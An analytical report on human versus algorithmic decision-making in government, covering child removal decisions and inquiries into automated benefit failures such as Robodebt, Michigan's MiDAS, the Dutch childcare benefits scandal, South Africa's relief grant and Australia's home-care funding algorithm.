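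When a court is deciding whether to remove a child from their parents, a lawyer can ask the social worker when the visit took place, what the worker saw and whether the parents had an innocent explanation. A worker who lies risks punishment. A program can list its inputs, but it did not make the visit and cannot be punished. This is a strong reason to have people collect the evidence and testify about it. It is a weaker reason to have a person weigh the evidence, because the safeguards on judges are written judgments and appeals, and a similar procedure could in theory apply to a machine. Naming a person as responsible also gives the parents more than someone to blame only if that person can change the result.

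### Weizenbaum's objection

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. It worked much better than he expected. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and some psychiatrists proposed automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, even if they can.

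Weizenbaum gave two main reasons for reserving some decisions to people. The first was that human judgment grows out of having a body, a childhood and relationships with other people, so a computer's intelligence will always be alien to human concerns, however impressive it becomes. The second was that some human functions involve respect, understanding and love, which a substitute would destroy even if it produced the same words. He was particularly offended when John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. He thought the question rested on the assumption that judging is a matter of having enough information.

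McCarthy replied in a review that computerised therapy would be moral if it cured people. Better technology cannot resolve their underlying disagreement, because McCarthy thought the result justifies the method, while Weizenbaum thought that in some relationships the method is part of what people need.

Weizenbaum's argument leaves pensions to computers and reserves for people at least the judgment of what is best for a child. It is harder to apply to cases in between. British officials who decide whether two people live together as a married couple have to consider love and devotion, but they do so to settle a benefit claim, and the couple may well prefer not to discuss this with a stranger. Weizenbaum gives no clear way to tell which tasks require wisdom or respect, so someone who does not already share his intuition about a case has little reason to accept it.

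Solove and Matsumi argue more cautiously that machines cannot yet bring emotion, morality and value judgments to decisions about people, and might never be able to. Language models now discuss moral trade-offs fluently, so an argument that machines lack these abilities is harder to defend than it was even in 2024. Weizenbaum's argument is less vulnerable because it never depended on machines performing poorly.

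### Grave and irreversible decisions

Perhaps the most common reason for wanting a person to decide is that a lot is at stake. The *Phase One Report* (2025) on disability decisions in American Social Security, by the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits, includes the priority of human decision-making among its four guiding principles. If the agency wrongly refuses a disabled person benefits, that person may lose their home before winning an appeal. A wrongful removal has no remedy comparable to the back payments that can correct most pension errors.

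The seriousness of a decision is, by itself, a reason to give it to whoever makes fewer mistakes. If a model were wrong half as often as family judges about when to remove a child from home, the seriousness of removal would be a reason to use the model. Leaving a child in a violent home can also cause irreversible harm. High stakes are therefore a more direct reason for precautions, such as a hearing beforehand and a second opinion, than for a human decision-maker.

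One version of the argument does support keeping people involved. Huq notes that human involvement makes state power slower and more expensive to use, which may be desirable, as with armed drones. A state that needs a social worker, a hearing and a judge to remove each child from their family cannot remove thousands in a week when someone lowers an algorithm's threshold. But the same delays may leave other children in danger, so this is a reason to keep people in the ordinary procedure and allow faster action in emergencies, as many countries already do.

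### The case for a better machine decision

Huq concludes that none of the usual arguments justifies a general right to a human decision, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Statisticians call a score calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the predicted outcome. Huq also requires that the system not depend on flawed training data, that it meet the industry's common performance standards, and that it respect due process, privacy and equality. Under Huq's proposal, courts should be able to enforce the right, and agencies should audit their systems instead of waiting for individuals to complain.

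The proposal leaves more room for human judgment than its title suggests. Huq would not use a machine where historical data are inadequate, where nobody can define a measurable outcome, or where the decision has an ethical component. Removal clearly has an ethical component, so Huq and most defenders of human decisions could agree to leave that part of the decision to people. They disagree mainly about predictions, and about benefit decisions where the relevant facts are clear.

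Calibration also leaves open a choice about fairness that people cannot settle with mathematics. Suppose a score flags some families as high-risk in two groups of 1,000. In both groups, half of the flagged families and 2.5% of the others later harm a child, so a flag indicates the same risk in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged families | 200 | 40 |
| Flagged families that harm a child | 100 | 20 |
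| Other families that harm a child | 20 | 24 |
| Families that harm no child | 880 | 956 |
| Share of these that the score wrongly flags | 11.4% | 2.1% |

A harmless family in group A is more than five times as likely to come under suspicion as one in the other group. Changing the threshold for one group would reduce that gap, but a flag would then mean different things in the two groups, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept. Huq discusses the same conflict in bail decisions and treats it as a problem of equality, separate from the right to a human decision. That seems correct, since human judges face the same conflict, even if they don't see it set out in a table.

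Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, object to comparing computers with an ideal official. They argue that human brains and government procedures also work like algorithms, and that people get tired, forget things, have racial prejudices and give in to group pressure. They say an agency should ask in each case whether the conditions for successful machine learning exist and whether the new system would demonstrably improve on the current one. They cite research estimating that an algorithm could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime. The estimate assumes that the algorithm decides, so it does not show what judges would do with its advice.

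The strongest evidence on this side is how much officials differ on similar cases. Coglianese and Lai mention marked differences between officials who decide disability benefits. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2017 that a typical claimant's chance of success on appeal could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. Krent and Morris (2016) write in *Inconsistency and Angst in District Court Resolution of Social Security Disability Appeals* that most of these disputes concern mental illness or musculoskeletal pain, which leaves judges a lot of discretion. Differences between federal judges in sentencing also grew sharply after the Supreme Court made the binding guidelines advisory in 2005. In one study that Huq cites, these differences doubled, and a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence.

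Child protection has the same problem. Doyle (2007), in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes*, studied Illinois, which assigned many cases to investigators by rotation. Some investigators were much readier than others to place children in foster care, so similar families had different chances of losing a child. In borderline cases, children tended to do better if they stayed at home. A decision that depends partly on which investigator is next in rotation is hard to call individual justice.

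Large differences between officials show that some of them must be wrong, but not which ones. A program could make every decision consistent by copying the harshest official. Coglianese and Lai point out that one faulty program may be easier to correct than hundreds of people, though the fault affects everyone until someone notices it. Solove and Matsumi add that people and machines decide so differently that a machine is not simply an official with the bias removed. A machine also gives more weight to whatever is easy to measure. Narayanan (2025) warns in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties may have little connection with what happens to people, which also depends on the organisation that uses it.

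Preferring people to algorithms can also lead to worse results. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a model that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose which pipes to check found far fewer. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) uses the term "algorithm aversion" for preferring people when algorithms perform better. The term seems fair for pipe inspections, because they don't involve judging a person. A parent in court may want more than an accurate result, so preferring a human decision there need not be a mistake.

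### Which parts of a removal decision a model could take over

*Predicting harm* is the part that best suits a statistical model, and Huq sees no general objection to making predictions from data about other people. But the model has to learn from the outcomes agencies record, which are new reports, placements and the injuries someone noticed, and none of these is quite the same as harm. Once an agency has removed a child, nobody can observe what would have happened at home. The court also needs to know what would happen if it acted differently, for example if the child stayed and a support worker visited twice a week. Huq thought in 2020 that machine learning handled such causal questions badly, but that this might change within a decade.

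A better model could plausibly produce most of the forecast of harm to a child. Someone would still have to decide how much risk justifies removing the child, because a 10% chance of a fatal injury is intolerable and a 10% chance of missed school is not. English courts also require the forecast to rest on proven facts about the family, so a high risk score would not be enough by itself.

*Finding that harm occurred* requires a different kind of evidence. Huq uses the philosopher Martin Smith's example of a laptop that shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from the odds that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past believes it is blue because it looks blue to her. If the screen was actually red, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend's mistake would need an explanation, such as a problem with her eyesight.

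A risk score is like the owner's belief. A family that resembles others in which 90% of the children suffered violence gets the same score whether or not this child did. An X-ray or a neighbour's account depends much more on what happened. Huq accepts this difference but does not think it gives anyone a right to a human decision, partly because a machine can examine individual evidence too. This reply is fair, since a model can compare an X-ray with the parents' account of a fall and might do it better than a judge. The distinction rules out group statistics as proof of what these parents did, whether a person or a machine decides. A better model could therefore take over much of the analysis, but someone still has to visit the home and talk to a frightened child, and the parents need a chance to challenge the model's conclusions.

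*Judging what is best for the child* includes some further predictions, such as how the child would do with a grandmother or in foster care, and a model could help with those. But the court must also weigh safety against the child's attachment to the parents, and perhaps against staying with a sibling or keeping a language and religion. Nothing that happens later shows whether a judge weighed these correctly, so a model has no correct answers to learn from. It could learn from past judgments, but then it would copy past judges' values and average out their disagreements.

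A language model could still write a thoughtful assessment, perhaps a better one than a tired judge would. The objection to letting it decide would then be about its authority. Role reversal and Weizenbaum's argument both apply however good the assessment is. Someone who rejects both would have to explain who gave the model its values and how the family could object to them.

### Stopping a payment automatically

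Suspending a benefit because the claimant did not reply is legally very simple in New Zealand, where by law the ministry "must suspend" it after the deadline. Suspension can also leave someone without money for rent. The arguments that lead to the same conclusion about pensions and removal lead to different conclusions about this decision.

The argument from individual justice gives little reason to have an official decide here, at least while the law allows no exceptions. The argument from role reversal gives little reason either, because nobody is passing judgment on the claimant. Huq's point about fixed facts suggests that human review would rarely add anything. But the stakes are high, and the claimant may have a simple explanation that nobody has heard. The ministry's backlog of unprocessed replies supports this concern.

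Requiring an official to approve each suspension would not resolve the conflict. An official who must suspend can check whether a reply is sitting in a queue, but can't help a claimant who was in hospital unless the law provides an exception. To give the official a useful role, parliament would have to change the rule, for example by letting officials continue payments in cases of hardship. It could also keep the deadline automated but prohibit stopping payments until someone has spoken to the claimant or made a serious attempt to. That would protect claimants better than requiring an official's approval, but it would require more staff.

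How much such a call would help is a question of fact, and so is much of the dispute about removing children from their families. Suppose that judges wrongly separate 20 families in every 1,000 cases and that a model would wrongly separate 15, without leaving any more children in danger. On accuracy alone, the model should decide, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would still have a reason to keep the judges. We would need evidence to know whether the real numbers look like this, and whether a judge who saw the model's answer would bring the errors down to 10 or up to 25. Two people who agreed on every number could still disagree about whether being judged by another person is worth five more wrongful separations.

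## What inquiries and courts found when automated benefit systems went wrong

Inquiries and court judgments give the fullest accounts of how automated benefit systems harm people, because investigators can demand internal emails and question officials under oath. They don't reliably show how often such systems fail, because systems that pay the right amounts don't prompt inquiries. Computer failures also don't prove that officials would have done better, and the British state pension errors arose in a largely manual system. But an inquiry can usually identify the exact fault, which makes it possible to ask whether an official deciding each case would have prevented it.

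### Australia's Robodebt

Australians on working-age benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only annual totals from employers. Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of figures to find people it had overpaid. If the figures did not match and the person supplied no other evidence, the department spread the annual total evenly over the period of employment, which employers often gave as the whole year. It then treated this average as the person's real income in each fortnight and calculated a debt from it.

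Suppose a benefit pays A$530 a fortnight, ignores the first A$100 of earnings and falls by 50 cents for each dollar above that. (The real rules were slightly more complicated.) A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$530 each time. Averaging produces a debt as follows:

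- annual earnings: 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000
- average per fortnight: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000
- supposed overpayment per fortnight: 50% of (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450
- supposed debt: 13 × A$450 = A$5,850

She reported everything honestly and owes nothing. If her neighbour earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and hid it while claiming the full benefit, the neighbour would really have been overpaid, by A$6,890. But the neighbour's annual total would also be A$26,000, so averaging would give her the same debt of A$5,850. Averaging cannot distinguish between the two women because the annual total does not show when they earned the money.

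An expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry explained in The Conversation that income averaging works particularly badly for students because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it would not comply with social security law, but the proposal to Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. The department also made the people it accused prove that they owed nothing. Someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from 2010, possibly from an employer that no longer existed.

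In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on income averaging had no legal basis, and it stopped using the method. The court later put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the department had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. The 2020 settlement included A$112 million in compensation. The A$1.2 billion figure often given in news reports consists mostly of refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

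The commission called the removal of the "human element" a key factor in the harm. This is correct but incomplete. Before Robodebt, officials investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and often asked employers for payslips, which would have cleared the woman in the example. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week. But an official told to average income would also have calculated A$5,850. Officials following the same unlawful instructions would have harmed fewer people mainly because they work more slowly.

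### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. The program looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the program recorded a finding of fraud.

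Fraud requires intent, and failing to answer a message is hardly evidence of intent. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, on top of repayment, so a person supposedly overpaid by $2,000 could owe $10,000 plus interest. The agency collected these debts from wages and tax refunds.

According to the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS also spread wages evenly over a three-month period. Someone who worked for a month and then lost the job would appear to have earned wages while unemployed, which is the same error as in Robodebt. At that stage, the federal appeals court had to assume the claimants' account was true. It held that treating people this way would violate their right to due process, which includes proper notice and a chance to respond.

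The agency's own review is firmer evidence. It found that MiDAS made 40,195 fraud findings with no official involved between October 2013 and August 2015, and that 85% of them were wrong. Officials took some part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the lower error rate may not be due to the officials. Officials still took part in nearly 10,000 false findings of fraud, which suggests that adding a person to the process is not enough.

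In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of the state constitution, and the state settled their case for $20 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials took part in the childcare benefits scandal from beginning to end. The tax administration paid most of parents' childcare costs in advance, required parents to pay the rest, and checked afterwards whether they had been entitled to the money. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €8,000, and a parent could prove only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000 in payments. The tax administration decided that she had not met the conditions and reclaimed the whole €8,000 instead of a proportionate amount.

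The parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) describes how officials stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency the parents used. Officials asked for evidence without explaining what was missing. They also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from a normal repayment plan. The committee concluded that basic principles of the rule of law had been violated, and blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration.

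From 2013, a statistical model also scored applications for the risk of error, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. One risk factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found the use of this factor unlawful and discriminatory. The model influenced whom officials investigated, but the demand for the whole €8,000 came from how the tax administration interpreted the law.

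Officials and judges had chances to stop the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, advised that its treatment of one group of parents was unlawful and that it should compensate them, but her superiors did not act. Parents appealed, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and reversed its position only in October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

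This case is the best evidence that a human decision-maker may not prevent an injustice. Caseworkers, lawyers and judges all saw individual files, but most thought the law gave them no choice. A defender of human judgment could fairly reply that these people were not really free to judge. In that case, requiring a person to make each decision does little good unless that person may also depart from the usual result.

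### Payments that Australia's software went on cancelling

A few years after Robodebt, Australian officials were again involved in unlawful decisions, this time because their software did not offer a choice that Parliament had given them. Jobseekers must carry out tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Those who repeatedly fail to do so without a valid reason enter a "penalty zone". They lose one week's payment for their first failure in the zone, two weeks' payment for the second, and the benefit altogether for the third, after which they must wait four weeks and apply again.

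Until April 2022, if an official decided that the person had no reasonable excuse for the last failure, the law required the payment to be cancelled. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so the official could decide against cancelling, for example if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. In the terms used for German and New Zealand law, a bound decision had become a discretionary one.

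The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the software was left unchanged and officials continued to record that a person had no reasonable excuse. The program then immediately cancelled the payment. The officials did not consider whether cancelling was appropriate, and had no opportunity to in the program. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful.

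#### 964 people or 9,642

The number of people who lost their payments was 964, as the news agency AAP reported. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives 9,642. In the overview of the Ombudsman's report, a footnote mark "2" directly follows the figure, so it looks like "9642" when the formatting is lost. The report's timeline gives 964, the same number the head of the employment department had reported to the Senate. Another 45 people lost payments automatically under a different provision after the department had decided to pause cancellations.

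#### How the error lasted for two years

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which drafted the amendment, thought the change only brought the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers, who had never meant the amendment to support automated decisions, assumed that the policy staff understood it.

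In April 2021, staff at Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, asked what removing the word "must" would mean and called it "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, the department wrote that the bill was not meant to change any processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

Later checks also missed the problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no evidence that the department had tested its software against the law itself rather than its own business rules. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in legislation, but its staff assumed the automated cancellations were lawful. Outside lawyers raised the issue in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations that July. The Ombudsman criticised it for leaving jobseekers to bear the risk in the meantime.

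The small number of people affected makes this failure harder to justify. There were 964 cancellations in about 27 months, or roughly 36 a month, and an official had already examined each person's excuse. Considering one more question would have added very little work. Having a person in the process did not prevent the failure because nobody had told the officials that they had a decision to make, and their screens included no prompt for one.

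### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, and applicants must have an income of no more than R624 a month to qualify. People can apply only online, and the social security agency, SASSA, checks their applications automatically. It looks for their names in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asks banks how much money each applicant received that month.

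If a man sends his unemployed sister R700 to buy medicine for their grandmother, the bank check counts the money as her income. This puts her over the limit, and SASSA refuses the grant. She can appeal to a tribunal, but the regulations forbid any evidence she did not submit when she applied. The application form gave her no way to upload a pharmacy receipt, so she cannot use one in her appeal.

Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged this system in the High Court and won. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work or investments. Financial support counts only if it is regular and the person has a right to it, so a gift from a brother does not count. The judge also held that the automated bank check was unfair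 and unreasonable, and noted that SASSA had called it a blunt instrument in its own reports.

Both sides accepted that the databases were also unreliable. People remained in them long after they had stopped studying or working. The government argued that applicants should correct their own entries. The judge called this absurd because the databases belong to the government.

Twala went further and found that the government kept these checks to reduce the number of recipients. By its own estimate, more than 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, but it had budgeted for 10.5 million. When stricter rules took effect in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month. If this finding is right, neither better software nor human officials would have solved the problem, because the budget would still have forced them to turn millions of people away.

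#### The government's appeal

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. No ruling had been reported by early December.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports both sides' arguments. Counsel for the Treasury said the wider relief the campaigners wanted would cost another R93 billion to R109 billion, and that online applications and database checks prevent fraud. Counsel for the social development department argued that the online system reaches 15 million people a month and that staff could never do this by hand. The campaigners' counsel replied that as many as 33% of applicants may be wrongly excluded, and that the social security agency, SASSA, receives a million appeals a month, of which 99% fail.

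These percentages come from an advocate, and the court has not adopted them. The estimate of wrongful exclusions resembles one from 2021 that the campaigners cited in the High Court. Researchers had suggested that old employment data led to the false rejection of about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The 99% failure rate for appeals is very weak evidence that the original decisions were right, because an appeal that checks the same data again and admits no new evidence would fail either way.

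Officials could not examine 15 million applications every month, as the department says, but they might manage the appeals. If a million appeals took ten minutes each, they would need about a thousand full-time officials, and considerably more if they required interviews. That would be expensive but not unreasonable for a programme with a budget of more than R30 billion a year. There would probably be fewer appeals if the bank check stopped counting gifts as income. The government conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow and should allow new evidence.

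The checks described in the judgment compare names with lists and deposits with a threshold, which a computer program could have done in the 1970s. The campaigners have won support from people who worry about artificial intelligence, though, and The Conversation published an article about the case titled *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

### Eligibility systems for American Medicaid

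About 66 million Americans get health coverage through Medicaid, and most states pay private companies to build or run the systems that help decide who qualifies. In October 2026 three Democratic senators published a report on four of these companies: Deloitte, General Dynamics Information Technology, Gainwell and Conduent. It has less authority than the other reports and rulings discussed here because it expresses the views of three minority-party senators and is not a Senate finding.

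According to CBS News' *Democrats demand tougher standards for companies running Medicaid systems*, senators wrote that states had patched their Medicaid systems together over decades, and that errors could be fatal for sick people. They want the federal government to set mandatory standards for the companies' contracts and publish them with data on each company's performance. The federal government has some power to insist because it pays 90% of the cost of developing the systems and 75% of the cost of running them.

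The companies replied that the states make the final decision. Deloitte wrote that state workers approve or deny eligibility, "not a private contractor or an automated system acting alone." All four denied having a financial reason to remove people from Medicaid, and Conduent said it earns less when enrolment falls. But the companies gave the senators no specifics about how they help states decide, and did not say whether states have to pay for correcting the companies' errors.

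Deloitte is right about who is legally responsible, but its answer is a weak defence of the software. If state workers do check every refusal, their checks have not prevented the errors, and if they mostly confirm what the program calculated, that calculation is the decision in practice.

In 2024 a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the state had unlawfully ended people's Medicaid coverage. One reason was that the state's system, built by Deloitte, did not reliably consider every category under which a person might qualify. For example, someone may stop qualifying as the parent of a young child but still qualify because of a disability. An experienced official might well have noticed the disability, at least if the person's file mentioned it. Correcting the program would have helped everyone in the same position.

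From 2027, millions of adults in more than 40 states must show that they work or do something similar for at least 80 hours a month, unless they qualify for an exemption. This will be much harder for automated benefit systems to handle than earlier questions, because a state can find many people's wages in a database but can't look up whether someone with cancer is too ill to work.

### Which faults an official could have prevented

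The faults in these cases fall into five groups, and most of the cases involve several of them.

| Case | Unlawful rule | Wrong data | Burden of proof reversed | Discretion removed | No working appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Annual income averaged over fortnights | | People had to find old payslips | | Department ignored what rulings meant for other cases |
| MiDAS | | Wages reportedly spread over three months | Silence counted as fraud | Nobody judged intent | Many people never saw the notice |
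| Dutch childcare benefits | Whole benefit reclaimed for a small shortfall | Nationality used as a risk factor | Parents not told what evidence was missing | Officials treated parents as groups | Highest court upheld the rule until 2019 |
| Australian jobseekers | | | | Software cancelled payments without the new choice | |
| South African grant | Every deposit counted as income | Outdated databases | Applicants had to correct government records | | New evidence not allowed |
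| Tennessee Medicaid | | Some categories of coverage missed | | | |

An official is most useful when the data are wrong. A phone call could have shown that the R700 was for medicine or that a student had graduated two years earlier. The official needs time to call and permission to accept the answer. Someone must also select the right cases, because no agency can telephone 15 million people a month.

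Individual officials offer little protection against an unlawful rule because they apply the instructions they get, as they did for years in the Netherlands. Some object, as Palmen did, but an objection helps only if it reaches someone who can change the rule. Independent lawyers who test a rule before it takes effect would probably protect more people than caseworkers who apply it afterwards.

Fixing a *reversed burden of proof* does not necessarily require an official in every case either. The agency could program the computer never to treat a missing reply as proof, and to send unanswered cases to a person before the agency collects any money. In Michigan, this would have stopped the worst of the accusations while the computer still matched records.

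When software has removed discretion from a decision, the discretion has to be returned to a person, or at least given to a program that Parliament has knowingly allowed to exercise it. The case of the Australian jobseekers shows that the person also needs an on-screen option to exercise that discretion and training on when to use it.

Human judgment matters most in appeals, provided that the people deciding them can hear new evidence and that the agency applies their conclusions to everyone in the same position. Australia's Robodebt scheme met only the first condition. From 2017 onwards, members of an independent tribunal ruled that averaging income could not by itself prove a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions many such rulings. The tribunal did not publish them, and the department chose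 not to challenge them in the tribunal's upper level, where the resulting decisions would have been public. It accepted its losses in those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income for more than two years.

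## Australia's home-care algorithm that assessors may not override

Most of the algorithms in those cases dealt with people's incomes or conduct. Since November 2025, Australia has used one to decide how much help an older person needs to keep living at home, which is much harder to express in numbers. A trained assessor interviews the applicant and fills in a detailed questionnaire. A program then sets the level of funding, and the assessor has to accept it even if it looks plainly wrong.

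This arrangement falls somewhere between full automation and decision support, because a person looks closely at the case but the official who signs the decision has no power to make a different one.

### From an interview to a funding level

The government introduced the questionnaire, called the Integrated Assessment Tool, in July 2024, according to *New tool to improve aged care assessments* by Wells, then the aged care minister. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), non-clinical assessors can carry out home support assessments, but comprehensive assessments require a clinical assessor. Assessors enter the answers in an online portal or an app, or write them on paper first.

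Some of the answers come from 11 validated instruments, standard tests that researchers have already tried on other patients. In the de Morton Mobility Index, for instance, the person attempts movements such as getting up from a chair. Others test memory or screen for depression, and one, designed for Indigenous Australians, assesses memory and thinking. Assessors use only the instruments relevant to the person's situation.

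An algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level in three stages, according to late-2025 briefing notes from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. It starts with what the person can and cannot do. It then takes account of how well the person's needs are already met, so a woman whose daughter helps her shower every morning may get a different result from one who has nobody to help her. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors" that make one person's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help.

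The algorithm seems to combine written rules with a simple statistical model, although the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls it rules-based. That description fits the first two stages, which the Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out. An official wrote in an internal email that the third stage consists of regression equations, which the Rules leave out. Such an equation gives each factor a weight, and analysts usually find the weights by fitting the equation to past cases. A family with a copy of the Rules could therefore check only part of the calculation.

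A second algorithm puts the person in a priority category, from standard to urgent, which affects how long they wait for the money.

### What one level is worth

The program, Support at Home, has eight ongoing funding levels. These were the yearly amounts when it began:

| Level | Funding per year | Difference from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A$10,731 | |
| 2 | A$16,034 | A$5,303 |
| 3 | A$21,966 | A$5,932 |
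| 4 | A$29,696 | A$7,730 |
| 5 | A$39,697 | A$10,001 |
| 6 | A$48,114 | A$8,417 |
| 7 | A$58,148 | A$10,034 |
| 8 | A$78,106 | A$19,958 |

People with the greatest needs lose the most help when they are placed one level too low. If an hour of help costs A$100, someone who belongs at level 4 but is placed at level 3 loses about an hour and a half of help a week, while someone who belongs at level 8 but is placed at level 7 loses nearly four hours.

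A wrong priority can matter just as much for someone whose condition is getting worse. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, and was told to expect a wait of ten to eleven months. One complaint is little evidence of how often this happens, but more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story.

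### How assessors lost the override

Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* explains that until November 2025, a clinical assessor gathered information and used professional judgement to approve a package of care. The new tool ended this, though that outcome was not obvious from the start. The department tested the tool's questions on 22,002 people in a three-month trial that began in April 2023, and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The consultants understood that further testing would settle how much of the final decision would stay with a person.

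The department decided how assessors could use the override shortly before the program began. Its officials were exchanging emails about it in mid-October 2025, and the department released an updated manual for assessors on 31 October, one day before the new law took effect. Under the manual, assessors could still override the result to recommend a short-term service, such as end-of-life care, or a nursing home, but not to move someone from one ongoing home-support level to another. The override button stayed in the software, but the department planned to monitor who used it and raise any improper use with the organisations that employ the assessors.

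The briefing notes contain answers to questions that officials expected. One was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The answer was no, although assessors should consider using culturally appropriate tests. Another was whether the calculation would allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances. The answer only described the algorithm's three stages, none of which lets an assessor add a circumstance that the questionnaire doesn't cover.

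The department gave a legal reason for the change. Section 78 of the Aged Care Act requires officials to classify people according to criteria in the Rules, and section 81-10 of the Rules sets those criteria so precisely that officials cannot choose a different level. The law had therefore made the funding level a bound decision, though an assessor still needs judgement to answer the questions.

This seems to be a correct reading of the Rules, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman later agreed that assessors have no authority to replace the result. It is weaker as a defence of the policy, because the government wrote the Rules and could have included an exception. Unlike the software that cancelled jobseekers' payments, this program does what the law requires, so checking whether it complies with the law would not reveal a problem.

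### The case for consistency, and the objections

The department's other reason was fairness. It wants people with similar needs to get the same funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. It also points out that money for aged care is limited.

Most critics give this argument too little weight. Assessors decide after spending an hour or two with a frail person and a worried family, without the people in the queue present, so they will probably raise the level more often than they lower it. If they moved a tenth of the roughly 390,000 people with ongoing packages from level 4 to level 5, it would cost about A$390 million a year, and people in the queue would wait longer unless the government increased the budget.

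The objection is that equal treatment by the program does not guarantee the right treatment. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* explains that designers would ideally assess a large number of people, record what care they needed, and then check whether those who got that care did well. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated from the answers how much support a person would need, and experts can disagree. The article also suggests that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, particularly for people with dementia or complex needs.

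The same article warns that errors in the 11 instruments compound. If each instrument had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 11 were right would be about 57%. The real problem is probably smaller, because few people need all 11 instruments, some errors cancel out, and a slightly wrong score often leaves the person at the same level.

The 22,000 trial assessments that defenders of the algorithm often cite are weaker evidence for it than one might expect from such a large trial. Taylor Fry judged whether the data were good enough to build a classification that would run alongside human funding decisions. It said it had not examined whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it determine funding. Assessors also rarely used some of the instruments. Fewer than 3%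 of participants completed the scales for incontinence or depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them, and few took the memory tests in the first half of the trial.

Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's advisory panel on aged care, compared the system to Robodebt, according to Aged Care Guide. The comparison fits the lack of human control better than the calculation, because anyone could use a payslip to show that Robodebt's income averaging was wrong, but no document proves that a person belongs at level 5.

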